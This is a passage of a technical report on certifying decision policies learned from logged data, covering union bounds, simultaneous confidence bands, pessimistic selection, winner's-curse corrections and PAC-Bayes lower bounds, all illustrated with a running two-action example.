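The union bound avoids splitting the log. For a fixed list of N candidates, each candidate's bound has an error probability of δ/N instead of δ. The probability that at least one of the N bounds fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, N × δ/N = δ. This holds however the errors are related, so all the bounds can use the same log. For logarithmic smoothing, the only change to the formula is that ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

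With probability at least 1 − δ, all N bounds hold simultaneously. The analyst can then look at all of them and choose a policy for any reason, such as its bound, cost or simplicity, and the chosen policy's bound is still valid.

Because N enters only through a logarithm, the bound falls slowly as the list grows. With λ = 0.01, the bound for "always B" is 0.520 if it is one of 10 candidates and 0.474 if it is one of 1,000. A larger λ works better when the confidence penalty is larger, and an analyst who had set λ at 0.018 beforehand would get 0.499 with 1,000 candidates. The bound for "always B" stays above 0.51 on a list of up to 27 candidates at λ = 0.01, and up to 138 at λ = 0.018. The best-looking of the 1,000 worthless rules would now get a bound of about 0.456 instead of 0.525, which is correctly below its true value of 0.51.

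The shares of δ need not be equal, as long as they add up to δ and the analyst fixes them before seeing the log. Suppose the analyst initially considered "always B" the most promising of the 1,000 candidates and gave it half of δ. Its bound at λ = 0.01 would then be 0.536, and the other 999 candidates would share the remaining half.

Sakhi and colleagues observe that every candidate gets the same penalty when λ is fixed and the shares are equal. The policy with the highest bound is then the one with the highest smoothed average, and the length of the list affects the certificate but not the choice. Smoothing can still change the ranking. For example, a rule might depend on an action logged once in 100 decisions and have 65 rewarded records of weight 100. Its unsmoothed estimate is 0.65, higher than the 0.60 for "always B", but its smoothed average is 0.451, lower than the 0.572 for "always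 B".

### Using the correlation between candidates

The union bound is wasteful when candidates resemble each other. If two policies agree in 99% of contexts, their estimates are too high or too low together, and covering both is hardly more difficult than covering one. Chernozhukov and colleagues exploit this with a simultaneous confidence band. They write each estimate as

V̂(π) = V(π) + s(π) Z(π)

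where s(π) is the standard error and Z(π) is approximately a standard normal variable. The Z's of different policies may be correlated. Suppose we subtract k standard errors from every estimate. All the resulting lower bounds hold exactly when the largest Z on the list is at most k. It is therefore enough to set k at the 95% quantile of that largest Z. To find the quantile, a computer draws many sets of normal errors with the estimated correlations and records the largest error in each set.

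For a single policy, k is 1.645. For 1,000 policies with independent errors it is 3.88, barely below the 3.89 that the union bound would require. But if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be only about 2.6. The table shows the lower bounds for "always B" with lists of different lengths:

| Method | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing and union bound, λ = 0.01 | 0.543 | 0.520 | 0.474 |
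| The same, with λ suited to the length of the list | 0.543 | 0.525 | 0.499 |
| Gaussian band, independent errors | 0.561 | 0.539 | 0.508 |
| Gaussian band, correlation of 0.9 | 0.561 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The last two rows rely on the normal approximation, so they are not strict certificates. Here the approximation also has to hold for all the policies at once, and far out in the tail. For averages of bounded quantities, Chernozhukov and colleagues give an error of the order of (ln⁵(Nn)/n)^(1/4). With 1,000 policies and 10,000 records, that expression is above 3. Since an error in a probability can't exceed 1, the result gives no definite guarantee at this size, even if the band works well in practice.

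A band can also cover infinitely many policies if their errors have only a few sources. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider an agency that divides a budget among J programmes. The errors for all possible divisions come from the same J estimated returns, so the critical value k is at most √J + √(2 ln(1/δ)), no matter how many divisions are allowed.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

With a valid lower bound for every candidate, the natural choice is the policy with the highest bound. This rule, called pessimistic selection, needs no further correction for the search because the 95% probability already applies to all the bounds holding at once.

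Pessimistic selection also limits how much the chosen policy can fall short of the best candidate. Write L(π) for the simultaneous lower bounds, π̂ for the policy with the highest one and π\* for the truly best policy on the list. If all the bounds hold, then

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π\*) − L(π̂)

≤ V(π\*) − L(π\*)

The first line holds because V(π̂) is at least L(π̂), and the second because no policy has a higher bound than π̂. The remaining term is the width of the bound at the best policy, meaning its true value minus its lower bound. If "always B" is the best of 1,000 candidates, with a true value of 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.499, the chosen policy can be at most 0.101 worse than "always B".

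It does not matter how poorly the other candidates are measured. Jiang and Xie stress the contrast with choosing the policy with the highest estimate, where the guarantee must allow for the worst error over the whole list because one badly measured policy can win by luck. They add that the argument also works with any other policy in place of π\*. If the log contains little information about the best candidate but a lot about a good one, the chosen policy falls short of the good one by at most the width of the good one's bound.

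The width at the best policy depends on the log, but its likely size can be bounded in advance. For logarithmic smoothing, Sakhi and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ λ E[ X² / (1 + λX) ] + 2 ln(2N/δ) / (λn)

where X is the weight times the reward under π\*. If "always B" is the best of 1,000 candidates and λ = 0.018, the right-hand side is about 0.21. The formula contains the weights of the best policy and of no other, so the loss is small if the logging policy often took the actions that the best policy would take.

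The regret bound of Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise depends only on how precisely the best policy's value is estimated, provided k is large enough. If k is zero, the rule chooses the policy with the highest estimate, and the bound grows with the largest standard error on the list. Both bounds are upper limits on the loss, so choosing the highest estimate won't necessarily do worse in a particular case. If all the standard errors are equal, the same policy is chosen whether k is zero or large.

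They apply the rule to American social programmes, using published estimates of the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. Among eight programmes for people over 25, the highest estimate was 1.39, for a package of support services called Holistic Wrap-around Services. Its standard error was 1.11, so its simultaneous lower bound was −2.14. Pessimistic selection instead put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, whose estimate was 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04, and nearly all of the rest into job training. The lower bound for this allocation was 1.04, or just over a dollar of benefits per dollar of net spending.

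For programmes aimed at younger people, the two high estimates were imprecise. The estimate was 1.84 for Head Start, a preschool programme (standard error 0.47), and 1.43 for a college grant in Wisconsin (standard error 0.38). Pessimistic selection split the budget about equally between them. Compared with funding Head Start alone, this lowered the estimated return from 1.84 to 1.64. It also reduced the standard error to about 0.30, because the two errors were assumed independent and so partly cancelled. The lower bound therefore rose from 0.48 to 0.76. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published intervals, some of which reflect more than sampling error, so the figures illustrate the method and don't settle how well the programmes work.

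### Correcting only the winner

A simultaneous bound covers all 1,000 candidates, although the analyst will report only one. Post-selection inference methods are designed to avoid this extra coverage by correcting only for how the reported policy was chosen. They usually assume this is the policy with the highest estimate.

One approach is to condition on which policy won. Given that "always B" won, its estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's, so it behaves like a normal variable cut off at the runner-up's score. The lower bound is the true value at which a score above the cut-off would have a 5% probability of being 0.60 or more. With independent errors, this bound depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the runner-up scored 0.51, the bound is 0.561, the same as without any selection, but it drops to 0.512 if the runner-up scored 0.58 and to 0.26 if it scored 0.595. Zrnic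 and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, cite a proof that intervals of this type have infinite expected length. The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limits how far the bound can fall. It first uses part of the error probability to build simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then also conditions on the winner's true value lying inside its interval.

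Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, ignores candidates that had no realistic chance of winning. It tests every possible set of true values. For each set, it allows a narrow margin of error around the candidates near the top and a wider one around each of the others, equal to half its distance from the best. The wider margins use very little of the error probability, which leaves nearly all of it for the candidates near the top. The interval for the winner consists of the values the winner takes in the sets that pass the test.

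The width of the interval depends on the scores. If the other 999 rules scored close to 0.51, as in the example, all would count as contenders, and the lower end of the interval would be 0.504, the same as for a full two-sided simultaneous interval. If they all scored close to 0.10 with the same standard errors, the lower end would be 0.553, as if "always B" had been the only candidate. These figures assume normal errors, but the method also works with any valid error bounds combined through a union bound.

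The zoom correction guarantees that at most 5% of its intervals are wrong overall, across many repetitions of the whole procedure, whichever policy wins each time. A conditional method guarantees this rate separately for each possible winner, for example among only the repetitions in which "always B" wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a specific drug, made because that drug won a trial, needs the conditional guarantee. In the paper's simulation, the zoom correction failed to provide it. A certificate as defined at the start of this report needs only the overall guarantee, which the conditional one implies.

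To avoid the enormous intervals, Bakshi and colleagues choose the winner by a lottery that strongly favours high scores. A candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a "temperature", and a low temperature makes the top scorer almost certain to win. Because the analyst designed the lottery, they know each candidate's exact chance of winning for any set of scores, which makes the conditional correction easy to calculate. In their simulation with normal data, choosing by lottery worked nearly as well as picking the top scorers, and much better than choosing on half the data. The older conditional intervals were 496% longer than theirs, and the intervals from the zoom correction were also longer.

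Andrews and Chen compared several of these methods on a public leaderboard that rates language models by users' preferences. Among all 394 models, every method selected the top-rated one, and the lower bounds differed by at most 4 points, roughly its lead over the runner-up. The conditional and hybrid bounds were the highest, probably because there was a clear winner. When they deducted the price of each model and considered only non-proprietary ones, the model with the highest estimate had a much larger standard error than the runner-up. Maximising the simultaneous bound then selected the runner-up, with a better guarantee than any method could give for the top scorer. This is a single data set, and Andrews and Chen had to treat the errors as independent, but it shows that correcting only the winner's estimate cannot improve the choice, because the correction comes afterwards.

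### Choosing a policy that will pass the test

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, start from the same weakness. They assume that a learned policy will face a significance test on held-out records, so they look for policies with the best trade-off between the expected improvement over the logging policy and the expected z-score (the improvement divided by its standard error).

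An extension of the running example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the cases fall into two equal groups. In the first, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%, as before. In the second, A still succeeds 50% of the time, but B only 52%. The logging policy chooses B 10% of the time in both groups. "Always B" would then improve on the logging policy by 0.054, with an expected z-score of 2.4 on 10,000 test records. However, always choosing B in the second group adds little value and a lot of variance. The policy with the highest expected z-score always chooses B in the first group, but only about 30% of the time in the second. Its improvement is smaller, at 0.047, but its expected z-score is 2.8, which raises the chance of passing a one-sided 5% test from 78% to 88%.

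Bastani and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The policies with the best trade-offs are randomised, and the one that is easiest to certify stays close to the logging policy, moving further away in cases where the treatments differ more and the outcomes vary less. They also show that for the policy with the highest expected value, more test records can lower the expected z-score, though it falls to zero only under rather contrived conditions. Their analysis assumes that the average outcomes under each treatment are known. In practice these have to be estimated with a model fitted to the training records, so the policy may be harder to certify than planned. The certificate is still valid, because the test uses outcomes that played no part in choosing the policy.

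### Certificates and confidence sets

The methods so far either choose a policy and then bound its value, or bound every policy's value and then choose. Andrews and Chen prove that an analyst who wants high certificates loses nothing by bounding first. The analyst uses the log to compute a confidence set, which is a set of possible states of the world that contains the actual one with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst then finds each policy's lowest value over the states in the set, chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest, and reports that value as the certificate.

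To see why this is enough, take any valid procedure that recommends a policy π̂ with a certificate L. Collect all the states of the world in which π̂ is worth at least L. The certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, so this collection contains the true state with the same probability and is itself a confidence set. The worst case for π̂ over the set is at least L by construction. The policy with the best worst case therefore gets a certificate at least as high as L, whatever the log. (If no policy attains the best worst case exactly, one can come as close to it as desired.)

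The theorem rules out the common practice of picking the policy with the highest estimate and then reporting its lower bound from a simultaneous band that allows for different standard errors. Picking the policy with the highest lower bound in the same band gives a certificate that is never lower and sometimes much higher, as for the social programmes, where it is 1.04 instead of −2.14.

But the theorem doesn't determine which confidence set to use. If each of two procedures gives the higher certificate on some logs, neither dominates the other. A best procedure exists in some simple problems, such as deciding whether to treat everyone when the only unknown is the average effect, but not in general for choosing among several policies. The theorem also covers useless certificates, such as a bound of 0 for every log. Dominance concerns the reported number, not the policy's true value. Holistic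 Wrap-around Services may be the best of the eight programmes, but a rule that maximises the certificate would not select it until more data had reduced its standard error.

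## How does a PAC-Bayes bound certify a policy learned from an unlimited family?

With N candidates, the union bound adds ln N to the confidence penalty, so it gives no useful bound when N is infinite. Most learned policies come from infinite families. A typical family scores each action with a formula whose coefficients can be any real numbers, and learning adjusts those coefficients. Dividing δ unequally among the policies doesn't solve the problem, because the shares must add up to δ. Only countably many policies can therefore have a share above zero, and a family with continuously varying coefficients has uncountably many.

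An older approach covers the family with a finite grid, fine enough that every policy lies close to a grid point, and applies the union bound to the grid. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims used this approach in an influential 2015 method for learning from logs. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, object that nobody can compute the required grid size, even for simple families. In practice, users replaced the unknown term with a tuned constant and so lost the guarantee. In some published experiments, the resulting method failed to improve on the logging policy.

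To use a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the analyst spreads a fixed amount of probability over the family of policies before seeing the data. The bound's penalty grows with the learned policy's distance from that starting distribution, rather than with the number of policies in the family.

### A policy as a mixture of rules

Consider deterministic rules, each of which picks one action in each context, and let θ label the rules. A probability distribution Q over the rules defines a randomised policy π_Q. For each new case, draw a rule from Q and take the action it picks. The probability that π_Q takes action a in context x is therefore the total probability, under Q, of the rules that pick a there:

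π_Q(a | x) = P_{θ∼Q}( rule θ picks a in context x )

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) applied this view of policies to learning from logs. In practice, there is no need to draw a rule, because drawing an action directly from π_Q gives the same result.

Many familiar policies already have this form. The softmax policy, for example, takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and picking the action with the highest total gives the same probabilities. Once the noise is drawn, the choice is deterministic, so softmax is a mixture of deterministic rules. Sakhi and colleagues (2023) prove that every policy can be written as such a mixture if the family of rules is rich enough, so the approach excludes no policy.

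The value of a mixture is the average value of its rules, V(π_Q) = E_Q[V(θ)], where V(θ) is the value of rule θ. The derivation below depends on this identity.

### Deriving the bound

The proof starts from the logarithmic smoothing bound for a single policy. The analyst fixes λ, δ and a prior distribution P over the rules before seeing the log. The posterior distribution Q may depend on the log. As before, Xᵢ(θ) is the weight times the reward. For a deterministic rule, it equals Rᵢ/pᵢ if the rule picks the logged action and 0 otherwise, where pᵢ is the logging probability of the action in record i.

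Step one concerns a single rule. The earlier proof showed that the product

M(θ) = Πᵢ (1 + λXᵢ(θ)) / (1 + λV(θ))

has an expectation of at most 1.

In step two, we average these products over the prior P, which gives M̄ = E_P[M(θ)]. Because P doesn't depend on the log, we can average over rules and logs in either order. Every M(θ) has an expectation of at most 1, so M̄ does too.

Step three applies Markov's inequality to M̄. With probability at least 1 − δ, M̄ is below 1/δ.

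Step four is the change of measure from P to Q. For every Q,

E_Q[ ln M(θ) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M̄, where KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(θ)/P(θ) ) ]

This follows because the average of M(θ) under P can be written as an average under Q of M(θ) × P(θ)/Q(θ). The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is E_Q[ln M(θ)] − KL(Q‖P). The KL divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability to rules that have none under P.

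Steps three and four together give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[ Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ(θ)) ] − n E_Q[ ln(1 + λV(θ)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)

Step five uses concavity again to reach the value of the mixture. The average of ln(1 + λV(θ)) under Q is at most ln(1 + λV(π_Q)), so we can put the latter in its place without breaking the inequality. The first term also simplifies. In record i, a rule that picks the logged action contributes ln(1 + λRᵢ/pᵢ), and any other rule contributes nothing. If qᵢ is the probability that π_Q gives to the logged action, the average contribution is qᵢ ln(1 + λRᵢ/pᵢ). Solving for the value gives

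V(π_Q) ≥ (1/λ) [ exp( (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ ln(1 + λRᵢ/pᵢ) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) − 1 ]

This is the linearised logarithmic smoothing bound of Sakhi and colleagues, with the signs reversed to convert costs to rewards. The new policy's probability multiplies the logarithm here, instead of appearing inside it as in the single-policy bound, so the estimate is linear in the policy.

Only step three can fail, and it doesn't involve Q. Step four is algebra that holds for every log and every Q. So on the 95% of logs for which M̄ stays below 20, the bound holds for all posteriors at once. The analyst can search for a posterior using the same records, by any method and for as long as they like, and the certificate for the one they choose is still valid. If the optimiser stops early or gets stuck, the certificate is still valid but lower than it could have been.

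### Two rules

In the running example, let the prior P put probability 0.9 on the rule "always A" and 0.1 on the rule "always B". The mixture π_P then takes A nine times in ten, so it matches the logging policy. London and Sandler point out that this prior is legitimate because the logging policy was fixed before the data existed.

With two rules, M̄ is 0.9 × M(A) + 0.1 × M(B). If M̄ is below 20, then M(B) must be below 200, since otherwise its term alone would reach 20. The confidence penalty for "always B" therefore rises from ln 20 to ln 200. The formula gives the same penalty, because a Q that puts all its weight on B has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 = 2.30, and ln 10 + ln 20 = ln 200. With λ = 0.01 the certificate is 0.520, the same value the union bound gave for "always B" on a list of ten candidates.

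The KL divergence thus generalises the unequal shares of δ from the previous section. If Q puts all its weight on one rule θ, the divergence equals ln(1/P(θ)), the penalty for giving that rule a share P(θ) × δ of the error probability. A prior that put half its weight on "always B" would give 0.536, the figure found earlier for half of δ.

The bound also covers every mixture of the two rules:

| Probability of B under Q | KL(Q‖P) | Smoothed average | Certificate |
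|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.497 | 0.467 |
| 0.1 (the logging policy) | 0 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.535 | 0.501 |
| 0.995 | 2.26 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.572 | 0.520 |

Each unit of KL divergence lowers the certificate by about 1/(λn), or 0.01. Moving from the logging policy to "always B" raises the smoothed average by 0.067 and adds a divergence penalty of about 0.023, so the certificate rises overall.

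The linearisation slightly lowers the bound for randomised policies. For the logging policy, the single-policy bound is 0.479, compared with 0.476 in the table. The linearisation does not change the bound for a deterministic policy, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and give the same result inside or outside the logarithm.

### The best posterior

For fixed λ, the Q with the highest certificate maximises

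Σᵢ qᵢ ln(1 + λRᵢ/pᵢ) − KL(Q‖P)

The solution follows from step four. The inequality there becomes an equality when Q(θ) is proportional to P(θ) × M(θ). M(θ) contains the unknown V(θ), but the same argument works with the numerator of M(θ) alone, and it shows that the maximiser is

Q(θ) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ (1 + λXᵢ(θ))

Each record multiplies the weight of every rule that picked a rewarded action and leaves the other weights unchanged. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1, and the resulting distribution is called a Gibbs posterior.

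In the example, each of the 600 rewarded B records multiplies the weight of "always B" by 1.1, and each of the 4,500 rewarded A records multiplies the weight of "always A" by 1.011. The products are e^57.19 and e^49.72, a ratio of about 1,740 in favour of B. The prior odds were nine to one against B, so the final odds are about 193 to 1 in its favour, and B gets a probability of 0.995. Leaving half a per cent on A lowers the smoothed average slightly but reduces the KL term by slightly more, so the certificate rises from 0.52023 for B alone to 0.52028.

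The update looks like Bayes' rule, with 1 + λXᵢ(θ) in place of a likelihood. But the bound requires no model of the rewards, and the prior P need not express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the certificate low but still valid.

Nobody can compute the normalising total exactly when there are millions of coefficients. The usual solution is to restrict Q to a convenient family, such as normal distributions over the coefficients, and maximise the same expression within it. Ordinary stochastic optimisation works well here because the estimate is linear in the policy.

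### Infinitely many rules

Suppose each case in the log has a risk score between 0 and 1, and rule θ picks B when the score is above θ. Let P be uniform over all thresholds. Any single threshold has zero probability under P, so a Q concentrated on it has infinite KL divergence and gives no useful certificate. But a Q spread evenly over a window of width 0.1 has a divergence of only ln 10 = 2.30, even though the window contains infinitely many rules. For a window of width 0.01, the divergence is ln 100 = 4.61. At λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, narrowing the window tenfold therefore improves the bound only if it raises the smoothed average by more than about 0.023.

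A union bound over a million evenly spaced thresholds would add ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 to the penalty for each of them. Because neighbouring thresholds agree on nearly every case, Q can cover many of them at once, which lowers the penalty. Unlike the Gaussian band in the previous section, this approach doesn't require estimating any correlations.

The prior also has to prevent memorisation. The earlier rule, which used visitor numbers to repeat each logged success and reverse each logged failure, got an impossible single-policy bound of 1.045. Suppose the family contains every assignment of actions to visitor numbers, and P chooses each visitor's action independently, with a probability of 0.1 for B. A Q that copies that rule for the 10,000 logged visitors and follows P for all other visitors has a KL divergence of about 12,260, which puts its certificate far below zero.

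The Gibbs posterior for this family is almost the same as the prior. The probability of B rises from 0.100 to 0.109 for a visitor with a rewarded B record, and the probability of A rises from 0.900 to 0.901 for a visitor with a rewarded A record. The certificate is 0.479, the same as the single-policy bound for the logging policy. It is valid even though the family is unlimited and the optimiser can use every reward.

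This prior and the two-rule prior both reproduce the logging policy, but they lead to very different certificates. Under the two-rule prior, "always B" has a divergence of 2.30. Under the visitor-by-visitor prior, taking B for all 10,000 logged visitors has a divergence of about 23,000, because the choices were independent and each one adds 2.30. The divergence depends on the distributions over rules, not only on the policies they produce. A PAC-Bayes bound can certify a policy from an enormous family only if the prior gives reasonable probability to rules that behave like that policy.

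### From McAllester's bound to logarithmic smoothing

London and Sandler started from a general PAC-Bayes bound by David McAllester, which applies to losses between 0 and 1. Weighted rewards can be much larger than 1, so they truncated the logging probabilities from below at some τ, which keeps every weight at or below 1/τ, and rescaled. With K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) and V̂_τ for the truncated estimate, their bound in terms of value is

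V(π_Q) ≥ V̂_τ − √( 2(1/τ − V̂_τ) K / (τ(n − 1)) ) − 2K / (τ(n − 1))

For "always B" with τ = 0.1 and the two-rule prior, this is 0.60 − 0.522 − 0.029 = 0.049. McAllester's bound is tight when the average loss is near zero. But after the rescaling, every record where the logged action was not B, or where B failed, counts as a loss of 1. These records make up 94% of the log in the example. The square-root term would vanish only if the estimated value were 1/τ = 10, and no policy can be worth more than 1.

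London and Sandler did not mainly want a certificate. They used the bound to find out what a learning method should penalise. If P and Q are normal distributions over the coefficients, with the same variance σ² and means μ₀ and μ, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

Centring the prior on the logging policy suggests penalising the squared distance between the new coefficients and the logging policy's. Standard practice was to penalise the distance from zero, which corresponds to a prior that chooses actions uniformly at random. They also proved a version of the bound that holds for every τ at once, so τ can depend on the data.

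In 2023, Sakhi and colleagues proposed maximising the lower bound itself on the whole log, and collecting more data with the old policy if the maximised bound doesn't exceed that policy's value. They objected to penalties with a tuned constant because the analyst has to choose among the resulting policies with the same unreliable estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. Their approach needs a much tighter bound than McAllester's, so they used a Bernstein-type inequality that depends on the second moment of the weights instead of their range. In the example, the bound is about 0.465 at λ = 0.01. Part of the remaining gap comes from a square-root term, about 0.024, that accounts for chance variation in which contexts arrived. The formula includes this term even though the example has no contexts.

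Both of these methods truncate, so they treat all actions with logging probabilities below τ alike. Exponential smoothing, introduced in 2023, raises the logging probability to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, an action logged with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 7.9 instead of 10, and one logged with probability 0.001 gets 501 instead of 1,000. This preserves the order of the weights but removes the ceiling that truncation puts on them. The bound for exponential smoothing also introduced new terms, so when the method did better than truncation in experiments, either the new weights or the new terms could have been the reason.

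In *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) aimed to separate the two. They proved one bound for any weights that depend only on the new and old probabilities of the logged action, including plain importance weights. The bound is two-sided, so it limits how far the estimate can be off in either direction. They chose this form because, unlike a lower bound alone, it also limits the learned policy's regret. But a two-sided bound makes a poorer certificate. With unmodified weights, λ = 0.01 and the same prior, their bound gives 0.429 for "always B", and they acknowledge that it can be loose for some logging policies.

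Gabbianelli and colleagues took the opposite approach, bounding the two sides by different arguments. Their PAC-Bayes lower bound for implicit exploration is the single-policy bound with KL(Q‖P) added to ln(1/δ):

V(π_Q) ≥ Ṽ(π_Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γn)

For "always B" with γ = 0.005, this is 0.518. They describe it as the first PAC-Bayes bound for learning from logs that doesn't need a minimum logging probability. Linearised logarithmic smoothing came later. Sakhi and colleagues proved that its bound is never looser than this one when λ = 2γ, as is also true for a single policy.

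All these bounds except McAllester's contain a parameter that the analyst has to fix in advance, and PAC-Bayes makes it harder to choose. The ideal λ grows with the total penalty, KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), but the KL divergence is unknown until learning is done. Suppose a learned policy matched the logged rewards in exactly the same way as "always B" but had a divergence of 50. Its certificate would be 0.04 with λ = 0.01 and 0.38 with λ = 0.042.

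Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, remove the parameter. An obvious approach is to try a grid of values of λ and apply a union bound, but they note that an earlier attempt of this kind didn't reach the best possible rate. They instead divide the possible values of the KL divergence into cells, choose the best λ for each cell, and apply the union bound to the cells. Their Hoeffding-type result is

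| V(π) − V̂(π) | ≤ (1/ε) √( (KL + ln(4π/(3δ))) / n )

where π inside the logarithm is the number 3.14 and ε is a floor under all the logging probabilities. In the example, the allowance is 0.259. With the best λ chosen in hindsight, it would have been 0.173. The two shrink at the same rate as the log grows, which is what they mean by "almost optimal". They also treat a Bernstein-type bound, whose allowance grows with 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. If the floor fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the Hoeffding allowance would grow tenfold and the Bernstein one roughly threefold.

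The certificates for "always B", all with δ = 0.05, the two-rule prior and a KL divergence of ln 10, are:

| Bound | Certificate | Two-sided? |
|---|---|---|
| London and Sandler, τ = 0.1 | 0.049 | No |
| Sakhi and colleagues (2023), λ = 0.01 | 0.465 | No |
| Aouali and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 0.429 | Yes |
| Gabbianelli and colleagues, γ = 0.005 | 0.518 | No |
| Sakhi and colleagues (2024), λ = 0.01 | 0.520 | No |
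| Gouverneur and colleagues, no λ | 0.341 | Yes |

Only the two bounds designed solely as lower bounds, with no range or variance term, exceed the target of 0.51. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gouverneur and colleagues' bound, because λ = 0.01 happens to suit this log and their bound doesn't benefit from that.

### Competing with a distribution

Gabbianelli and colleagues also have a theorem that looks like a certificate but isn't one. Their algorithm computes the Gibbs posterior for the implicit exploration estimate. Call it Q̂. They prove that, with high probability, for every distribution Q\* over policies,

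V(Q\*) − V(Q̂) ≤ (KL(Q\*‖P) + ln(2/δ)) / (γn) + 2γ C(Q\*)

Here C(Q\*) is the expected value, under Q\*, of the reward divided by the logging probability plus γ. (They print ln(1/δ), but the proof combines two bounds, and Sakhi and colleagues restate it with ln(2/δ).)

In most PAC-Bayes bounds, the distribution inside the KL divergence is the one the analyst learned. Here it is Q\*, a comparator for the learned policy. The theorem holds even when Q\* is the best distribution in the family, which nobody knows. It bounds the learned policy's regret relative to Q\*, and the KL term makes the bound looser for comparators farther from the prior. If the true value of "always B" is 0.60, the right-hand side for it is 0.120 + 0.057 = 0.177, so the learned policy is worth at least 0.60 − 0.177 ≈ 0.42. But an analyst can't calculate this from the log, because C(Q\*) and V(Q\*) depend on the true average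 rewards.

### Deploying one rule instead of the mixture

The certificate is for π_Q, which chooses at random, so two identical patients could get different treatments. Organisations may dislike this and be tempted to learn Q and then deploy a single rule instead.

One way to use Q is to draw a single rule from it and keep that rule. The certificate then holds only on average over the draw, as Gabbianelli and colleagues say of their own guarantee. If half the rules in Q had a value of 1 and half had a value of 0.04, the mixture would have a value of 0.52, but a single draw would be equally likely to give an excellent rule or a terrible one. Drawing a new rule for each case instead lets the good and bad rules average out over many cases.

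Another option is to use the mean of Q, which is popular when Q is a normal distribution over coefficients. A policy's value is linear in its action probabilities but not in its coefficients, so the mean can behave very differently from the mixture. Suppose a rule has one coefficient and gives a low dose when it is below −1, a high dose when it is above 1, and a medium dose in between. If Q has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the mixture gives the medium dose only 26% of the time, while the mean rule always gives it. If the low and high doses are each worth 0.71 and the medium dose is worth 0, the mixture is worth 0.52 and the mean rule is worth 0.

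Shrinking Q around its mean would make the two agree, but would also increase the KL divergence. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 to the divergence with one coefficient and 181 with 100 coefficients. At λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, adding 181 is enough to make any certificate vacuous. The divergence becomes infinite as Q shrinks to a single point.

The mode, meaning the most probable action in each context, is safer, and a simple argument shows how much of the certificate survives. Suppose π_Q gives the most probable action a probability of at least q in every context. Then the mixture's shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − V(π_Q), is at least q times the mode's. If L is the certificate for the mixture, it follows that

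V(mode) ≥ 1 − (1 − L)/q

For the best Q in the two-rule example, q is 0.995 and L is 0.520, so "always B" is worth at least 0.518. With the same L, the guarantee would be 0.467 at q = 0.9 and only 0.04 at q = 0.5. The guarantee stays close to L when the learned policy is nearly deterministic and falls as the policy becomes more random.

When the prior gives the chosen rule positive probability, a better way to certify it is to use the bound directly, because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, including the one concentrated on that rule. For "always B" this gives the 0.520 in the table, almost the same as for the best mixture. In a continuous family no single rule has positive prior probability, so the straightforward way to certify one is to test it on records not used in learning.

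## May the prior or the family of policies depend on the data?

The prior must not depend on the log, though the posterior may depend on it in any way. The proof in the previous section averages M(θ) over rules and over logs, and the two averages can be taken in either order only because the prior is the same for every log. A prior that depends on the log can concentrate on whichever rule had the luckiest records, and then the average of M(θ) can be far above 1. The family of rules that the prior covers must be fixed beforehand for the same reason.

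Dziugaite and Roy (2018) point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may depend on the distribution that generates the data, though not on the sample. An analyst who doesn't know that distribution can't use this freedom directly, but some of the methods below use it indirectly.

### A prior chosen after seeing the scores

In the running example, the prior gave "always B" a probability of 0.1, and the certificate was 0.520. Suppose an analyst computes the scores of both rules, sees that B did better, and only then declares a prior with all its probability on B. The posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero and the formula returns 0.543. That is the bound for a policy fixed in advance, but the analyst chose B after seeing the scores, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds. A reader can't detect this from the number, because an analyst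 who had chosen B before opening the log would have got the same one.

Letting the prior depend on the data does more harm when the family of policies is larger. Placing the prior on the top scorer among the 1,000 rules each worth 0.51 again gives the false lower bound of 0.525, and placing it on the rule that memorised each visitor's outcome again gives the impossible 1.045.

### Learning the prior on half the log

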